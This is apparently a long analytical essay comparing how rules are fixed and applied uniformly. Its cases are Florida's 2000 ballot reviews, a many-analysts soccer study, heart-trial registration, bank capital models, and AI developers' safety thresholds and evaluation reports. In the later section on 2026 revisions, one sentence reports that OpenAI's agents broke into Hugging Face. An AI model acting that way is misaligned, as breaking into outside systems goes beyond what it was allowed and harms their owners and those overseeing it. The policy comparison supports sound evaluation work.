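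He kept the holding narrow. The violation occurs when a candidate uses a statewide rule to challenge ballots only in chosen counties, and the state then enforces a newly announced rule retroactively against only those voters. A candidate need not challenge every ballot in the state, since some irregularities happen in only one place. North Carolina could still require ID from all overseas voters in later elections.

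Myers also objected on due process grounds, citing the constitutional protection against arbitrary government action, to changing the rule after the vote. The argument for fixing rules in advance rests on a line of decisions he reviewed at length, rather than on *Bush v. Gore*, because the majority in 2000 seemed willing to accept a standard written in December, after the vote.

After a Rhode Island primary, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the law did not allow absentee ballots, which officials had been issuing for about seven years, and threw out 123 of them. In 1978 a federal appeals court found this fundamentally unfair to people who had followed official instructions. In a 1998 case from Hawaii, officials had said they would ignore blank ballots on a proposal for a constitutional convention, but after the vote the state's Supreme Court decided to add them to the "no" votes. An appeals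 court allowed the change because nobody had plausibly left the question blank in reliance on the old rule, and officials had counted every ballot.

Courts therefore usually ask whether voters relied on the old rule and whether the new one takes away their votes. A new rule that adds ballots can also be unfair. In Alabama in the 1990s, federal courts refused to let the state count between 1,000 and 2,000 absentee ballots that lacked the notarization or witnesses its officials had always required, and one judge compared counting them to ballot-box stuffing.

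Myers ruled differently on the voters who said they had never lived in the country. The state constitution had always limited voting to residents, so he found no unfair change of rule for people who really had never lived there. But there was evidence that officials had misclassified perhaps more than 10 percent of the group, and he held that the state could not discard their votes without giving them a chance to object.

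The trial judge ordered the state to certify the original count. Griffin conceded two days later, according to Salon's *Still angry* (2025), so no appeals court reviewed the judge's carefully argued decision.

### Whether the ruling set a precedent

The majority in *Bush v. Gore* said it was considering only "the present circumstances", so Myers had to address that limit before applying the ruling. He took those circumstances to be a state supreme court that had the power to assure uniformity but approved uneven treatment instead, a description that also fit North Carolina.

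Many scholars had expected the limitation to prevent the ruling from serving as precedent. In *Bush v. Gore and the Future of Equal Protection Law in Elections* (2001), the law professor Hasen gave three reasons for doubting that the majority was serious about its equal protection holding: they had limited it to the facts, they had called voting a fundamental right without applying the strict test that normally goes with such rights, and the five justices usually took a much narrower view of equal protection. Hasen had been an unpaid consultant to Gore's lawyers, but other scholars reached the same conclusion. Laurence Tribe wrote that the decision belonged to no constitutional tradition and would be hard to extend.

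Hasen also considered what would happen if judges did take the holding seriously. Earlier law had established that every adult citizen may vote and that votes carry equal weight. The ruling would add a third level of equality, in the procedures and machines used for voting. He expected better equipment in poor areas and more reliable counts. He also thought losing candidates would gain a pretext to ask federal courts to overturn results, and that local officials would be less willing to try new methods.

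Morley tested these predictions by reading all 471 federal and state rulings that had cited the case by June 30, 2020. He concluded that it had become a "fully enforceable, generally applicable election-law doctrine", even though the U.S. Supreme Court had never cited it in a majority opinion. The number 471 overstates the case's influence, because many judges cited it for undisputed points or to reject it. Plaintiffs' wins are better evidence. In 2012, for example, a federal appeals court objected to an Ohio settlement that counted certain defective ballots only if the voter had used the last four digits of a Social Security number as identification.

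Outside election law, courts have almost always refused to apply Bush v. Gore. They have declined to extend it to the death penalty, to a union election, and to the "reasonable doubt" instructions that Stevens had compared with Florida's standard. Equal protection restrains governments, so these rulings could not directly bind a private AI developer.

Hasen called the case dead in 2007 and said in 2013 that it was still basically dead except in one federal circuit, which includes Ohio. But Mother Jones (2025) reported that he expected Griffin's appeals to fail because the due process and equal protection arguments were strong. The federal appeals court for the western states declined to use the ruling in a 2011 case about San Francisco's ranked-choice voting, but applied it as "relevant precedent" in 2025. Morley has the stronger argument about elections, though the skeptics were right about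 nearly everything else.

### How much variation courts accept

Stevens had thought it strange to tolerate unequal voting machines but not unequal readings of ballots. Several lower courts later objected to unequal machines as well. In 2002 a federal judge in Illinois wrote that a state "cannot" constitutionally let counties choose voting systems with significantly different accuracy. Another court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over Ohio's 2004 election, in which waits at polling places had ranged from two to twelve hours.

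Judges are more tolerant when a difference affects only how convenient it is to vote. Some Illinois counties offered early voting at several sites, others only at the clerk's office, and at least eight had none on weekends. A federal judge upheld the arrangement in 2007, reasoning that state law guaranteed every voter a minimum and that variation above it was irrelevant. Morley finds this hard to reconcile with equal treatment, since some counties still give their voters more chances to vote. Judges in such cases have relied on an older principle that a state may make voting easier for some people without doing so for everyone.

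Courts are strictest about how officials read the marks on a ballot, and generally want a standard more specific than "the intent of the voter". But they have disagreed about what to do when the written rules don't cover a mark. New Mexico's secretary of state had issued 30 pictures of oddly marked ballots, with instructions for each. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court decided that officials in a precinct could also count a mark that matched none of the pictures, if they all agreed on what the voter meant. The judges accepted that two precincts might read the same mark differently, because a rule with no discretion would throw out real votes.

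Montana's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in 2005. Voters in a state legislative race had filled in the bubbles for two candidates and crossed one out. The state's rules did not cover this, and the court rejected the ballots, reasoning that *Bush v. Gore* did not allow officials to use their own judgment. The trial judge had also insisted on treating identical ballots alike, but had counted each one for the candidate whose bubble was not crossed out.

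## Studies in which the same material was judged under different rules

Courts rarely learn how much differences in rules mattered, because officials normally judge each ballot only once, by whatever rule they use. To measure the effect, someone has to judge the same ballots again under other rules. A group of American news organizations paid for such a review of Florida's ballots in 2001. Researchers and regulators have since done something similar with a statistical dataset and with bank portfolios. A comparison of medical trials is relevant to the separate issue of setting rules in advance.

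### Florida's uncounted ballots

The group, which included the Associated Press, the New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN, hired NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, to examine ballots that had not produced a valid vote for president. NORC's coders inspected 61,190 undervotes and 113,820 overvotes, or 175,010 ballots in all. GantNews reports that 153 field workers spent a total of 6,500 hours on the project and that it cost nearly $1 million.

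Dan Keating, a Washington Post journalist who helped design the review, explains the method in *Democracy Counts* (2002). Coders recorded what they saw at each candidate's position, such as a dent, a chad loose at one corner, or a circled name beside an empty oval, without deciding whether the ballot was a vote. A computer then applied one rule after another to the same records. Canvassing boards had described and judged each card in a single step, so nobody could later tell whether two boards had seen different things or had seen the same thing and counted it differently.

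Three coders independently described each undervote. The group used only one coder for most overvotes, after a trial in three counties showed that people seldom disagreed about marks a machine had already read. NORC excluded political activists and tested the coders' eyesight. The news organizations gave every team a light box, since lighting affects whether a dent is visible.

In the results below, a mark on an undervote counts as present if at least two of the three coders saw it. Most of the results come from Keating, but the two-corner and Palm Beach figures come from CBS News' *Chads, Scanners And Votes*.

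| Ballots counted and rule applied | Leader |
|---|---|
| All uncounted ballots, each county using its own stated rule | Gore by 171 |
| All, only fully punched chads and limited optical-scan marks | Gore by 115 |
| All, any dent or optical-scan mark | Gore by 107 |
| All, at least two corners of the chad detached | Gore by 105 |
| All, at least one corner detached | Gore by 60 |
| All, a dent counts if the card has a pattern of dents (Palm Beach) | Gore by 42 |
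| All ballots in the four counties where Gore sought recounts | Bush by 225 |
| Undervotes statewide, as the Florida Supreme Court ordered | Bush by 430 |
| The same order, as counties said they would carry it out | Bush by 493 |

In this table, the winner depended on which ballots the counters examined. The treatment of dents, which lawyers had fought over for weeks, never changed the result. If every dent and every optical-scan mark counted, undervotes gave Bush a net 300 votes and overvotes gave Gore a net 885. Gore could win only if the overvotes were examined, which the Florida judges had not ordered.

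Many of the recoverable overvotes were "double-bubble" ballots, on which the voter had marked a candidate and also written in that candidate's name. These ballots showed the voter's choice about as clearly as a ballot can, yet officials in at least seven counties did not count them, while officials in 34 counties did, according to The Times' *Many Voters Simply Did It Wrong* (2001). Gore lost up to 288 votes because of the inconsistency. Escambia County rejected double-bubble ballots cast at polling places but accepted absentee ones, many of them from military voters, who tended to favor Bush.

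The Miami Herald and USA Today had already hired accountants to review the undervotes, except in some counties that had recounted by hand. In their figures, the rule for reading chads did change the winner. Bush led by 1,665 if any mark counted and Gore led by three if only clean punches did, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Newspapers complete Florida recount*, so the generous rule that Gore's side wanted was the best one for Bush. Once the two papers and their partners added the overvotes, the pattern reversed, and Bush led under the strictest rules and Gore under the most lenient. In NORC's data, Gore also led under a strict rule. The newspapers had examined 171,908 ballots, according to CNN's *Bush would win recount of disputed ballots* (2001), so their review and NORC's covered much the same material and still disagreed.

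Bush's supporters welcomed the accountants' figures. One supporter, James Bopp, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida election review shows Bush won, sort of* that the figures prove that using different standards in different counties produces different results. They don't quite prove that, because the newspapers applied each rule to every ballot they reviewed. NORC's data provide a better test. Gore led by 171 votes when each county followed its own rule, and by 42 to 115 under the uniform rules. In a full count, then, the inconsistency that the U.S. Supreme Court condemned would have changed Gore's margin but not the winner, although counties would still have treated individual voters unequally.

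### How often the coders agreed

NORC compared coders two at a time, position by position, and found 95.9 percent agreement on the most common type of punch card and 99.1 percent on optical-scan ballots. These figures make the coders look more consistent than they were, because most of the ten presidential positions on most cards were blank. If one coder saw a vote for Gore and another saw an empty card, they still agreed about the other nine positions.

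Keating looked only at the 24,006 ballots on which at least one of three coders saw a vote for Bush or Gore, counting dents as votes. All three saw the vote on 15,884 of these ballots, and they split on the other 8,122, or 33.8 percent. For optical-scan ballots, the rate of disagreement was 8.1 percent.

The rate of agreement was lower under a stricter rule. When a punch-card vote required two loose corners, the number of disputed cards of the most common type fell from 7,840 to 875, mainly because fewer cards qualified as votes. Undisputed votes fell from 13,413 to 1,143, so the disputed share rose from about 37 to 43 percent.

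Because coders sometimes disagreed, the group also needed a rule for resolving disagreements, and that rule could decide the election. Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Florida House of Representatives during the dispute, made this objection in the Washington Examiner's *Florida 2000* (2001). The data allowed two rules for optical-scan marks, six for punch cards and two for settling disagreements between coders, which makes 24 possible statewide counts. Each candidate won 12. In Keating's figures, Gore led by 107 votes if dents counted. The ballots on which only two of the three coders saw a vote favored him by 326, so requiring all three to agree would have put Bush ahead.

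The coders' politics measurably affected what they recorded, despite the screening. On the common punch cards, the odds that a coder recorded a mark on Bush's chad were about 28 percent higher for Republicans than for Democrats. Democrats were slightly more likely to find marks for Gore. Elhauge wrote that Democrats were 25 percent more likely to deny that a mark was for Bush. That overstates the gap in Keating's figures, because coders in both parties usually recorded no mark at all. Elhauge's claim that a hurried count by partisan officials would have been worse is better supported.

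### Choosing among the uniform rules

Five of the full counts in the table each used a uniform rule, so requiring uniformity gave no reason to prefer one over another. Choosing between them still required an argument about which marks were really votes, and NORC's records helped with that.

Keating compared the presidential mark on each failed ballot with the same voter's choice for U.S. Senate. Among punch-card voters whose presidential votes had counted, 86 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans chose the same party for both offices. Where the presidential mark was only a dent or a chad loose at one corner, the figures were 82 and 79 percent. Accidental dents would not follow party lines so closely. These marks matched the Senate choice slightly more often than did the fully punched chads the machines had missed, which even a strict rule would accept.

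This is good evidence that most dents were attempted votes, but it can't show that any particular dent was one. A loyal Democrat who rested the stylus on Gore's name and then decided not to vote for him would also fit the pattern.

Keating also found that both campaigns had argued against their own interests. Gore's lawyers wanted punch-card undervotes treated generously, which would have favored Bush, while Bush's lawyers complained that the recount left out overvotes, though counting them could have elected Gore. A standard written in December might therefore have been less slanted in its effects than people feared, if only because each side had misjudged which rules would help it. Elhauge, by contrast, thought Gore's team was trying one combination of ballots and standards after another until something worked, in which case an early wrong guess would have done it little harm. He wanted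 lawmakers to set the rule before anyone knew whom it would help.

The review could not reproduce a real recount. Keating called it the best approximation of what was on the ballots, not a firm prediction, because no county would have used three independent coders and a computer. Elhauge noted that 1,345 ballots were missing and that NORC's lead statistician considered margins below a few hundred votes too close to call. All of Gore's leads were that small. NORC's aim was to assess how reliable the three main types of ballot system were, according to the record of its data, *2000 Florida Ballots Project* (2015), and not to name a winner.

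### Twenty-nine analyses of one dataset

Silberzahn and colleagues studied how experts judge evidence more complicated than a dented chad. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), they gave 29 teams the same data on soccer players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards (which send a player off the field) to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Each team chose its own statistical method.

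The teams reported their answers as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that skin tone made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that dark-skinned players had twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against dark-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant effect.

Much of the analysts' choice was about what to adjust for. A defender probably gets more red cards than a striker, so an analyst may want to compare players in the same position. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of adjustments. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* describes how the teams reviewed one another's methods, without seeing the results, and could change their own before the final round. Their results still varied, and neither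 the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their peers' ratings of the work readily explained the variation.

These results are evidence about uniformity rather than pre-specification, because the 29 estimates would still have differed if every team had committed to its method before seeing the data. The split between 20 teams and nine exaggerates the disagreement, since two teams with almost the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the line for statistical significance. Two nearly equal success rates can likewise fall on opposite sides of an AI developer's 30 percent threshold.

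The design can't show which team was right, because nobody knows the true effect. It also doesn't show how far analysts would go to get a particular answer, since none of these teams had a product that depended on the result.

Auspurg and Brüderl reanalyzed the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021) and attributed the disagreement to an ambiguous question. It could ask whether referees treat players who differ only in skin tone differently, or only whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards for any reason. Analysts should adjust for position under the first reading, but perhaps not under the second. Once they defined precisely what they wanted to estimate, Auspurg and Brüderl found that the results fell within a narrow range.

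Their criticism is persuasive, and it changes the remedy, because a common method is of little use until people agree on what they are measuring. But the original teams were specialists, and they still interpreted the same sentence differently, much as Florida's boards did with "the intent of the voter". A capability threshold that refers to "significantly" helping a novice leaves similar room for interpretation.

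### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence for fixing a rule in advance comes from medicine. A large trial of a heart drug may record outcomes such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If researchers can decide afterwards which of these to judge the drug by, they have a good chance of finding one that improved. To prevent this, researchers register the trial in a public database before the results are in and name its primary outcome, the one they will use to judge the treatment.

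*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. All were supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government funder, and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8 percent) did.

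Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Kaplan and Irvin also reported that about half of the later trials found a benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Under the older practice, researchers in some of those trials might have presented that measure as the main result and called the treatment a success.

The comparison provides almost no evidence about uniformity, because researchers registered their own outcomes and two teams testing similar drugs could choose different ones. It is also the weakest match for the other cases here, because nobody judged the same trial under both systems. The later trials tested different treatments on different patients, and medicine had changed by then.

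Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the decline in successful trials. It was not easily explained by researchers comparing new drugs with existing treatments instead of placebos, or by industry sponsoring fewer trials. Journals' preference for positive findings did not explain it either, and The BMJ (2015) noted that 88 percent of the trials had been published.

A harder objection is that by 2000 heart patients were already receiving effective drugs, which left less room for a new one to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Nearly all of these trials began to be registered at about the same time, so there was no group of later unregistered trials for comparison. Registration plausibly caused part of the drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much.

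### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have a stronger reason than soccer researchers to prefer a particular answer. Regulators require them to hold capital, a cushion against losses, in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. Large banks may calculate that risk with their own models once a national supervisor has approved the models. A lower risk estimate lets a bank hold less capital, which is usually more profitable.

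In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, published several tests of how much banks' capital models differed. For trading risk, it sent banks identical hypothetical portfolios and asked how much capital their models would require. On the most diversified portfolio in the January exercise, the highest answer was more than double the lowest. In a second round, published in December, the answers usually varied more for more complex positions.

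The Committee's July report on lending compared how 32 banks rated borrowers that many of them had in common. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. Replacing a bank's own estimates with the typical ones could move a reported capital ratio of 10 percent by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though for most of the banks the change was less than one point.

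The banks' rules were pre-specified but not uniform. All the banks worked under the same international framework, and supervisors had approved their models before the Committee sent out the portfolios. Some of the variation in the trading exercise arose because supervisors had ordered certain banks to multiply their models' results by a larger safety factor than others used. Of the four cases, this is the closest to AI developers applying their own tests to their own models.

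When banks assess identical portfolios, they cannot explain different capital figures with the usual excuse that one bank holds safer assets. The comparison does not establish the correct amount of capital, and a low figure could come from a better model as easily as from one designed to favor the bank. An invented portfolio may also contain assets that a bank would never buy and has not built its model to handle.

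The Committee accepted that some variation was likely when banks used their own models. Defenders of those models added that if every bank used the same one, they would all miss the same danger and might rush to sell the same assets when it appeared. In 2017 the Committee set a limit instead of requiring a single model. Banks may still use their own calculations, but the total risk they report cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives.

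## How labs' written thresholds and test reports differ

The Basel Committee could send every bank the same portfolio and compare the answers, but outsiders who study AI developers usually have to compare the developers' safety frameworks and the model reports (or system cards) that give test results for each new model.

One lab's documents may cover a kind of attack that another's leave out. Two labs that cover the same attack may test for it in different ways. Even if they run the same test, they may disagree about which score means that a model has crossed the threshold.

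### Two ways to define a dangerous cyber capability

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds in Anthropic's February 2026 policy, Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels, High and Critical.

| Policy | What a model must do to cross the cyber threshold | Compared with |
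|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – |
| Google DeepMind | Help attackers enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Not stated |

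A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means the help a model adds to what people could already do. A model crosses either of OpenAI's two thresholds by having certain abilities, whether or not anyone would suffer more harm as a result.

Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected annual harm from one kind of attack as

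E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. To find the additional harm from AI, they subtract the figure without the model from the figure with it, and add up the results for every kind of attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how a model could meet OpenAI's definition and miss Google DeepMind's. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into mid-sized companies, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for an expected total of $100 million. Then a model appears that can carry out the whole attack unaided. Attempts double, the success rate rises to 3 percent, and the total reaches $300 million. If the companies are reasonably hardened, the model meets OpenAI's High definition because it automates the attack from end to end. But Google DeepMind would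 have to decide whether the additional $200 million of harm, spread over hundreds of break-ins, is severe. It is well below the $1 billion in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and that figure refers to a single incident, not a year's total.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose expert teams make ten attempts a year to shut down a power grid, each with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A model that cannot run an attack, but helps the experts with one difficult step, raises that chance to 6 percent. Expected annual harm rises from $1 billion to $6 billion, an increase most people would call severe. Yet the model could well fall below OpenAI's High level, because it has not automated the operation or let the experts attack on a larger scale.

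Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but they note that a model can reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. They are probably right about typical cases, since a model that automates attacks on defended companies will usually do a lot of additional harm. The definitions differ when there are many attacks that each do little damage, or a few that each do a great deal.

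An evaluator can check much of OpenAI's definition in a simulated network. Applying Google DeepMind's also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and how much harm they would do without it. Nobody knows that baseline well. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the annual global cost of cybercrime, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The attack volumes and success rates in their own model are illustrative assumptions.

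Expected harm also depends on who can use the model, so Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model available through a company's public interface, lower for one limited to vetted customers, and possibly higher for one whose weights anyone can download. An ability-based definition gives the same result in all three cases. Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by considering the risk before any safeguards.

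### Revisions in 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their policies before Anterola and colleagues published their comparison on July 20, 2026, but the revisions did not affect the comparison's findings on cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, its fifth version that year. It has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but still none for cyberattacks. A 2025 version listed cyber operations as a possible serious risk but described the threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". Anthropic removed the category in February 2026 without settling either. The company addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents, which may include a threshold for cyberattacks.

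Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on April 17, kept the previous cyber wording. The main addition was a set of lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers a model's ability to evade oversight, but none covers cyberattacks. A reviewer at GovAI, an AI policy institute, objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the lower and higher weapons thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain how to tell them apart in practice.

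OpenAI now defines its cyber risk thresholds in two documents, and the wording differs. The Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, divides cyber risk into three tiers. The top tier repeats the Critical definition. The middle tier repeats most of the High definition but adds that the model must give substantial uplift to "small organizations". A model that mainly sped up the work of a large state hacking agency could therefore meet the High definition but not the definition of the middle tier.

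OpenAI also plans to extend the older document, the Preparedness Framework, to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. It announced this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun by August 18. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing Critical threshold in *Path to Astra*.

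### Biological weapons and automated research

The thresholds for biological weapons are closer together. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the wording from a dozen companies, including Microsoft. The table combines these excerpts with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2026 versions. It shows the threshold at which each company first expects a model to help relatively unskilled or poorly funded people do severe damage.

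| Developer | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Add expected harm at a severe scale in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
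| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Microsoft, High | "Medium-skilled" people, such as those with a STEM education | Develop and deliver a known weapon | Not stated |

Some of the differences are only in wording. A biology graduate could be both OpenAI's novice and Microsoft's medium-skilled actor. Others could change a result. A model that helped this graduate grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's definition, but might not meet Anthropic's or Microsoft's, which also require help with deployment or delivery.

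The baseline for measuring uplift also matters. If a developer compared each new model with the AI already available, each might add too little to cross the threshold, even though together the models had made a weapon much easier to build. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and for novel weapons Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes all generative AI.

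Companies also differ about how bad an outcome has to be for their thresholds to cover it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Both companies could call such harm catastrophic, though the events differ greatly in size.

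For automated AI research, the policies are more precise. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if AI developers' effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Google DeepMind has one threshold for models that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost as people, and another for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model that cost three times as much as the staff it replaced would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

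Anterola and colleagues found that a measure based on the rate of progress could cover all three companies' thresholds for automated research. These thresholds also show that developers can put numbers in a policy when they want to. Doing so is easier for automated research than for weapons, because a company can observe its own research, but nobody can safely observe how many people would build a weapon.

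### What twelve frameworks contain

METR also checked which elements appear in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, and eleven describe security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds (the exceptions are Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's). Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

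METR looked for common elements in the companies' policies and found many, but two companies' capability thresholds can still differ greatly. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, lists capabilities that "could facilitate biological security threats", a description that would fit a fairly weak model. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds, arguing that they offer flexibility while the science is immature. Elon Musk's xAI and the coding company Magic rely much more on numerical benchmark scores. METR warns that each policy reflects a distinct approach.

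Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much the same twelve companies had committed to. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They based 65 weighted criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, their reasons for it, and quotations from the framework.

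Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would get 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore in commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

This imaginary best company would score lowest, at 39 percent, on analyzing and evaluating risks, the group of criteria closest to a judging rule. It would score 75 percent on governance. Stelling and colleagues think a developer should ideally state the greatest risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity, and then pair measurable signs of danger with measurable levels of protection. For instance, if a model breaks into the test network in 30 percent of attempts, the developer might require safeguards that block a stated share of attacks. Every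 company scored below 25 percent on stating the risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

Most of the companies also used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep discretion over important decisions, such as whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold the companies to account.

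The percentages depend on a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a young field. They also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and scoring involved some judgment, so a score of 34 percent does not mean a company is twice as safe as one that scored 17. A low score also doesn't show that companies disagree, because all twelve frameworks could leave out the same things. The evidence of vague wording is more useful than the ranking because readers can check it against the quotations.

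Some companies have weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. This is a problem for any rule a developer sets for itself, because a threshold is fixed in advance only if the developer doesn't change it after seeing a model's test results. Outsiders can use dated versions to check whether a revision came before the model's release, but not whether it came before staff first saw the scores.

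### How developers report their tests

Frameworks rarely give the details of a test, so readers have to look for them in the model report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what these reports should contain. They began with question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge, partly because developers seemed to agree more about thresholds in this area than in most others.

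STREAM is a checklist of 28 items in six groups. Under STREAM, a report should explain which danger the test relates to, how evaluators built and graded it, and how they drew out the model's abilities. It should give the results with a measure of uncertainty, compare them with human performance or explain why not, and include the developer's interpretation. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

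Two STREAM items directly concern judging rules. One is whether the report states what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The other is whether it states what evidence would have shown its conclusion to be wrong, and whether the developer recorded this before running the test. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's primary outcome in advance. STREAM grades the reporting and does not require developers to use the same cutoff, or a good one. A well-documented bad test can therefore score higher than a good test that the developer describes in two sentences.

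*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and the group then settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They found some subjective judgment unavoidable even with a detailed scoring guide.

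The totals vary because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. OpenAI's report partly or fully met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report at the time was probably worse. All three came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so their scores are weak evidence of how the companies report tests now.

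Most of the criteria were partly met by at least one report, so the companies could have improved by copying one another. Every report missed the same seven criteria. None included an example question, fully described how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what would have disproved its conclusion. The last omission matters most here because, without that statement, a reader cannot tell whether the developer chose its interpretation before or after seeing the score.

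Nominally similar tests were also hard to compare. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The nonprofit SecureBio, which developed it, recommends asking for every correct answer in a list. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer, which is much easier. (SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out.)

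| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| Choose every correct answer (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% |

o3 looked no better than the older o1 on the easier version of the test, but scored nine percentage points higher on the harder one. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have been too close to the maximum to distinguish the two models. A developer comparing o3 with o1 could have found either no increase in ability or a clear one, depending on which version it used.

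The reports also left out different information. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no labeled confidence intervals. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. That looks more alarming than an improvement on the previous Gemini, though the comparison is not quite fair to the experts, who took the harder version of the virology test.

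### Turning a score into a verdict

The documents say a fair amount about the harm developers fear, less about the tests, and least about how developers use test scores to make decisions. The three leading companies do describe this last step in their policies, and they leave room for judgment in different ways.

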